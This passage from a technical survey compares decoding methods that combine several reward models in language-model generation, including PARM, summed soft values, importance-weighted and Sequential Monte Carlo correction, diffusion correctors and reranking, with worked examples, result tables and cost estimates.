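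*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) conditions a reward model on the user's weights. It builds on GenARM, which trains a small language model for each reward and treats the log-probability of a response as its score. GenARM's decoder multiplies the frozen model's next-token probabilities by those of the small models, with exponents set by the user's weights. PARM replaces the small models with one and adds a low-rank update BWA to that model's original parameters, where B and A are thin matrices and W is a small matrix computed partly from the user's weights.

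The table compares PARM with GenARM. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's results dominate. Lin and colleagues also report the average inner product of weights and rewards, which is the mean combined reward over all the weightings tested.

| Test | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, PARM | Mean combined reward, GenARM | Mean combined reward, PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
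| Two rewards, 7B frozen model | 99.34 | 113.38 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Two rewards, 65B frozen model | 114.76 | 121.73 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| Three rewards, 7B frozen model | 44.38 | 82.12 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

In the three-reward test, PARM also used a third as many trainable parameters as GenARM and generated 512 tokens in 39 seconds instead of 48. Lin and colleagues attribute the better scores to joint training, which they say teaches the model the trade-offs between rewards. The two-reward tests do not isolate the effect of joint training, because PARM trained for two passes through the data and GenARM for one. Both trained for one pass in the three-reward test, and PARM still scored clearly higher. None of these scores includes a KL penalty, so a difference in steering strength could account for some of the gain.

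PARM's training, however, minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each kind of preference, and this has a different solution from training on the combined reward r_w. Suppose one response beats another by 4 on helpfulness and loses by 1 on harmlessness, and people's choices follow the usual logistic model. They prefer the first response with probability 0.98 when judging helpfulness and 0.27 when judging harmlessness. With equal weights, the combined reward favours it by 1.5, which gives a preference probability of 0.82. The weighted loss instead fits the average of the two probabilities, 0.63, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.51. If the two sets of labels always disagree on a pair, equal weights make the fitted difference zero, however large the advantage on either reward.

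With conditioning, PARM's decoder still multiplies the frozen model's next-token probabilities by the reward model's and rescales the result at each token. PARM's formula for whole responses rescales only once, so the decoder and the formula can give different probabilities even when there is only one reward.

A conditioned model does not always do better in practice. By adding separately learned values, Carleton and colleagues got results beyond most of PARM's frontier, although PARM's scoring model started from a 7-billion-parameter network and theirs from the much smaller TinyLlama. They attribute this to their repeated training rounds. Improving the separate values can evidently more than make up for the error introduced by adding them.

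Carleton and colleagues also point out that a conditioned model needs full retraining whenever the developer introduces a new reward, whereas with separate value functions the developer only has to add one more function. The developer can reuse the old responses by scoring them with the new reward model, but the conditioned network has to learn a larger set of trade-offs.

### What each option requires

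For m rewards, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Functions to learn | Data | Exact when | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence Correction | m soft values and one correction that takes the weights as an input | Varied text and the m policies' probabilities | Values and correction are exact | Control tasks with two rewards |
| Correction at equal weights, rescaled | m soft values and one correction per pair | The same | Rewards are jointly Gaussian | Control tasks with two rewards |
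| GPI | m policies, each evaluated on m rewards | Text from every policy, scored on every reward | One single-reward policy is best from each next prefix onwards | Control tasks with two rewards |
| Joint distribution | One joint predictor | Reference completions scored on every reward | The predictor is exact | Language models with one reward only |
| Means and covariances | m(m+3)/2 outputs | The same as for the joint distribution | Rewards are jointly Gaussian | None found |
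| Scaled rewards | m separate reward distributions | Reference completions, which may differ by reward | Rewards are independent given the prefix | None found |
| Value conditioned on the weights | One network that takes the weights as an input | Responses scored on every reward | The network is exact | Control tasks; PARM is a related method for language models |

No published work appears to have tested Divergence Correction, joint reward distributions, covariances or scaled rewards on a language model with several rewards. Hunt and colleagues consider it an advantage that Divergence Correction can be learned without observing all the rewards for the same experience. This matters for a robot, which may record only the reward for its current task, but less for text, because a developer can run every reward model on every stored response.

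A developer could run a small test of the joint distribution with little compute. For two yes-or-no rewards, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is short, the network needs to output only four probabilities per prefix. The developer could compute both the weighted sum of soft values and V_w from these four outputs, so a comparison of the two decoders would use the same network and training data.

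## Can the error be corrected during decoding, without further training?

A decoder that adds soft values oversamples responses that pass through prefixes where the single-reward optima differ. The formula for its distribution q gives how much it oversamples each response, so a developer can draw several responses and choose among them in a way that cancels this bias.

### Overlaps as importance weights

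Importance sampling uses samples from one distribution to estimate another. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Rearranging the formula for q gives this ratio for a response y:

π_w*(y|x) / q(y|x) = exp(Δ(x)/β) × B(s_1) B(s_2) ⋯ B(s_T)

Only the product of overlaps differs between responses to the same prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues used this product to measure the token-level gap, but it can also correct the decoder's output. Computing it takes no extra work, because the decoder already divides by B(s) at every token. The correction gives more weight to responses whose prefixes caused little disagreement and less to the rest.

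In the three-token example at β = 0.25, the decoder picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.417, 0.165 and 0.417. The overlap is 0.266 after A and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying each probability by its overlap gives 0.111, 0.165 and 0.417, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the optimal probabilities, 0.160, 0.239 and 0.602.

The same weights appear in constrained decoding, where a decoder blocks tokens that would break a rule. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the decoder writes one string with probability 0.9, but the tokens allowed at one step have only 1% of the model's probability. The string's weight is therefore 0.01.

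The decoder draws K responses and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, the resulting estimate is consistent but biased, meaning that it converges to the target as K grows but is off for any finite K. With one response, the weights have no effect and A comes first 41.7% of the time. This falls to 27.6% with two responses, 20.7% with four and 17.6% with ten, compared with 16.0% under the optimum.

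### Correcting the learned values as well

Like Divergence Correction, weights built from overlaps leave any training error in the value functions. Comparing the decoder directly with the intended target corrects that error too. Let F(s) be the weighted sum that the decoder actually uses, and let

M(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(F(sa)/β)

be the number it divides by at prefix s. The combined optimum is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r_w(y)/β). Dividing this by the decoder's probability for y gives, up to a constant,

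exp((r_w(y) − F(y))/β) × Π_t M(s_t)/exp(F(s_t)/β)

With exact soft values, the first factor is 1 and each factor in the product is B(s_t). With inexact values, the first factor replaces the predicted value of the finished response with its true reward, so the developer must run the reward models on every finished response. The weighted responses then converge to the combined optimum however poor the values are. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use weights of this form in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They call exp(F/β) a twist function, and their optimal twist for the combined reward is exp(V_w/β).

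This can also correct a decoder that adds expected values. If F = U_w, each factor in the product is exp(G/β), where G is the decoder's one-step gain at that prefix. The factors therefore give more weight to prefixes where later steering gains a lot, which this decoder undervalues. In the three-token example the factor is 3.76 after C and 1 elsewhere, which turns the decoder's probabilities of 0.286, 0.427 and 0.286 into the optimal ones.

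Uneven weights waste samples. A common measure of the waste is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, 100 responses have an effective sample size of about 79 when the decoder adds soft values and about 67 when it adds expected values.

The correction cannot restore a response that the decoder cannot generate. If the decoder is restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, like that of Carleton and colleagues, it can at best reach the optimum among responses made of those tokens.

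### Sequential Monte Carlo

Weighting finished responses means writing all of them to the end, including those that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights during generation. For a decoder that adds soft values, the algorithm is:

1. Start K copies of the prompt, each with weight 1.
2. For every unfinished copy, compute the next-token probabilities, multiply the copy's weight by B(s), and draw a token from q.
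3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, resample: draw K copies with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give them all the same weight. Copies with high weights may now appear several times, and copies with low weights may disappear.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every copy is finished, then pick one in proportion to the final weights.

With inexact values, M(s)/exp(F(s)/β) replaces B(s), and the factor with the true reward enters at the end.

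Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply this algorithm to products of language models. They prove that drawing tokens from the rescaled product minimises the variance of each weight update. A developer who already sums soft values can therefore keep the decoder unchanged and add only the weights and the resampling.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses SMC to make a language model obey constraints such as a programming language's grammar. They report that SMC outperformed methods that apply the constraints only to finished text, while using five to ten times fewer samples. Their tasks included writing Python and database queries, where an error is often detectable before the code is finished. A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may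 become detectable later in the text, in which case SMC would save fewer samples.

### Where the weights break down

A product of many overlaps can vary enormously. Suppose the logarithm of B(s) varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 200 tokens, the logarithm of the product has a variance of 2. If it is roughly Gaussian, the effective sample size is e⁻², or 14%, of the number of responses sampled. After 500 tokens it is 0.7%, so a hundred responses would be no more useful than one. *Power-SMC* (2026) gives this variance as the reason for applying weights step by step on long sequences.

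Resampling keeps the weights even but can discard text that would have ended with a higher weight. The running weight covers only disagreement that has already appeared, so the weighted copies still give a prefix s too much weight, by a factor of exp(Δ(s)/β). Suppose a response can open in two ways, D and E, which are equally likely under the decoder. After D, the overlap is 0.5 at the next token and 1 from then on. After E, it is 1 for fifty tokens and then 0.05. D's final weight is ten times E's, but for fifty tokens E's running weight is twice D's. If the decoder keeps two copies of each opening and resamples early, it loses both copies of D about one time in five, and later weights cannot restore them. A learned correction, as in Divergence Correction, could supply the missing factor earlier.

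Inexact values raise the number of samples needed. Chan and colleagues cite a result that this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the decoder. Zhao and colleagues measured that divergence for decoders steered by values learned for a single target. When the target was toxic stories, a test of rare outputs, their best value function gave a divergence of 1.07, or about three samples. When the decoder had to fill in 15 missing tokens to fit the 10 that followed, the best of four ways of learning values gave a divergence of 7.43, or about 1,700 samples. Summing values learned for separate rewards would add the additivity gap to this error.

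How much resampling helps is unclear. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling made no difference to the results on toxic stories once the learned values guided the choice of tokens. Chan and colleagues found that varying the resampling threshold changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, and concluded that most of the gain at ten copies comes from the weights. Loula and colleagues, however, attributed part of their improvement to resampling. Without resampling, the method reduces to drawing K responses and picking one by weight, which is much simpler to build.

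### Tests on products of language models

Chan and colleagues illustrate the error with GPT-2, a small language model. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find physicists who are also authors. Multiplying token by token put too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", compared with multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. Words such as "a" are likely after either prompt, so multiplying token by token favours them before it is clear whether a good ending will follow.

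They then scored 200 completions with a third prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product's probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token product's. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the search that collected the completions kept those with high token-level scores, and narrowing the range of those scores tends to lower their correlation with anything else.

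The main tests replace the two specialised models with two prompts for the same model, each with weight one half, and use ten copies and 100 problems per task. The most direct comparison is a word-sorting task with the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4. The token-by-token product was right 26.2% of the time, the same as the better single prompt, and SMC was right 28.5% of the time. The 95% intervals for the product (±1.6 points) and SMC (±1.1 points) overlap slightly.

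Across tasks, the accuracy of the product tended to rise over the first few copies and level off beyond ten. SMC on the product did not always beat the better prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 36.9% to 41.9% on database queries but lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 54.5% on multiple-choice questions. A better approximation to the product helps only if the product is a good target for the task. For reward-trained policies, the product is the right target by construction, but none of these tests used such policies or measured reward minus a KL penalty.

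The running times show what the correction costs. The table gives seconds per document for a task that required output in a set format.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-by-token product of two prompts | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| SMC, 10 copies | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| SMC, 25 copies | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| SMC, 75 copies | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Ten copies took only 2.2 to 2.4 times as long as the plain product because the hardware processes copies in parallel. The ratio may be higher in a well-optimised system. The plain product took six to eight times as long as a single prompt, although two prompts should take only about twice as long, which suggests a large fixed overhead. Combining models with different vocabularies is far slower. Chan and colleagues do it byte by byte, which takes 76 to 155 seconds per document with ten copies.

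### The same weights in diffusion models

A diffusion model removes noise by following its score, the gradient of the log-density of partly cleaned images. Adding the scores of two models is the counterpart of multiplying next-token probabilities, and Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, point out that, except in special cases, it does not sample from the product. Their remedy is to give each image a weight W that changes as the noise is removed. For exponents w and 1 − w,

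d log W = −(σ_t²/2) w(1−w) ‖∇log p_1 − ∇log p_2‖² dt

where p_1 and p_2 are the two models' densities and σ_t sets the amount of noise in a step. Images on which the models disagree lose weight.

This is the logarithm of the overlap B for one short denoising step. Over a time dt, the two models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance, σ_t² dt, and with means that differ by σ_t² dt times the difference in scores. Putting these into the formula for the divergence between two Gaussian policies gives the expression above. In image generation, users often choose an exponent above 1 for one model and a negative exponent for the other, to make an image follow its prompt more closely. Then w(1−w) is negative, and a larger difference in scores raises the weight.

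For common diffusion models, the weights need no extra network evaluations, because the sampler has already computed both scores in order to add them. The sampler still has to generate several images together and resample them. Skreta and colleagues report better molecules when they combine models for several properties, and better images from prompts. Their derivation assumes that the models are exact, as does the derivation of the overlap weights for text.

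One can also correct each denoising step instead of weighting the results. Hamidieh and colleagues show that the combined model's prediction equals the weighted sum of the separate predictions plus a term containing the gradient of a log-normaliser. PoEM leaves this term out.

### Estimating the combined value from completions

A decoder can avoid separate values altogether by estimating V_w when it needs it. For each candidate prefix sa, the reference policy writes n completions, the reward models score them, and the decoder computes

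V̂_w(sa) = β log[(1/n) Σ_j exp(r_w(y_j)/β)]

The rewards enter already combined, so there is no additivity gap, and the user can change the weights at any time.

A small sample makes the estimate too low on average. The average of the exponentials is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the mean of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. Zhao and colleagues state the same inequality for SMC estimates of normalising constants. After token C in the three-token example, where V_w is 0.831, the mean estimate is 0.500 with one completion, 0.666 with two, 0.773 with four and 0.812 with eight. With a single completion, the mean estimate is the expected value U_w.

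The bias is worst for prefixes whose good endings are rare, so it does not cancel between candidates. After A and B, every completion has the same combined reward, so one completion gives the exact value and only C is underestimated. A decoder that uses fresh estimates picks C 40% of the time with one completion per candidate and 56% with four, compared with 60% under the optimum.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. For a response of 192 tokens, generating eight completions for each of 40 candidates at every token takes about 5.9 million tokens. Choosing a block of tokens at a time takes far less computation. At each step, the reference policy proposes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, and the decoder estimates V_w after each block from eight completions. It then picks a block with probability proportional to exp(V̂_w/β). This rule omits the reference probabilities because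 the blocks are already sampled from the reference policy. The whole procedure generates about 138,000 tokens, or 720 times the length of the response, and the reward models have to score about 1,400 completions.

### Reranking whole responses

Reranking scores only finished responses, where the rewards add exactly. The decoder samples N responses from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r_w/β). The distribution of the chosen response converges to the combined optimum as N grows. The more common version, best-of-N, takes the response with the highest combined reward. Both versions need the reward models but no prefix values.

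In the three-token example, best-of-4 reranking has a mean combined reward of 0.800 and a KL penalty of 0.144, for an objective of 0.657. The optimum is 0.684. Adding soft values gives 0.637, and adding expected values gives 0.633. Reranking does well here because one in six reference responses is the best possible one.

Choosing among N samples from the reference policy works badly when good responses are rare. No selection rule can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of N, so the result's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log N. With 100 samples the limit is 4.6, which is about the divergence Carleton and colleagues measured (4.65) when they steered their 7B model for harmlessness alone. For helpfulness alone the divergence was 18.64, which a reranker would need at least about 120 million samples to match. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, weighted samples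 from the unsteered model generally included none of the target stories, which were those a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic.

One compromise is to draw responses from the decoder that adds values and then rerank them. Choosing the response with the highest combined reward would count the reward twice, because the decoder already favours high-reward responses. The correct weights are the ones derived above. In the three-token example, B, with a reward of 0.6, gets the same weight as C with its good ending, and only A gets a lower weight.

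### Cost compared with plain addition

The table assumes a response of 192 tokens and the settings used above.

| Method | Tokens generated | Prefix values or specialised models | Reward models during decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 192 | Needed | Not needed |
| Ten weighted responses, or SMC with ten copies | 1,920 | Needed | Needed only to correct the learned values |
| Completions after each block | 138,000 | Not needed | Needed |
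| Completions after each token | 5.9 million | Not needed | Needed |
| Reranking ten reference responses | 1,920 | Not needed | Needed |

Reranking uses less compute per token than methods that evaluate a value function at each step. Methods that multiply the probabilities of specialised models also use more memory than reranking. Shi and colleagues load one model per reward, and save memory by storing each as a small set of changes to a shared model. SMC also needs memory for the intermediate state of every copy.

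An assistant that shows its reply as it writes can use plain addition, since every token is final once drawn. With SMC, resampling may at any point discard the partial response the user is reading, and reranking can't be done until all the responses are complete. Estimating V_w after each block allows the reply to appear one block at a time, with a long wait before each.
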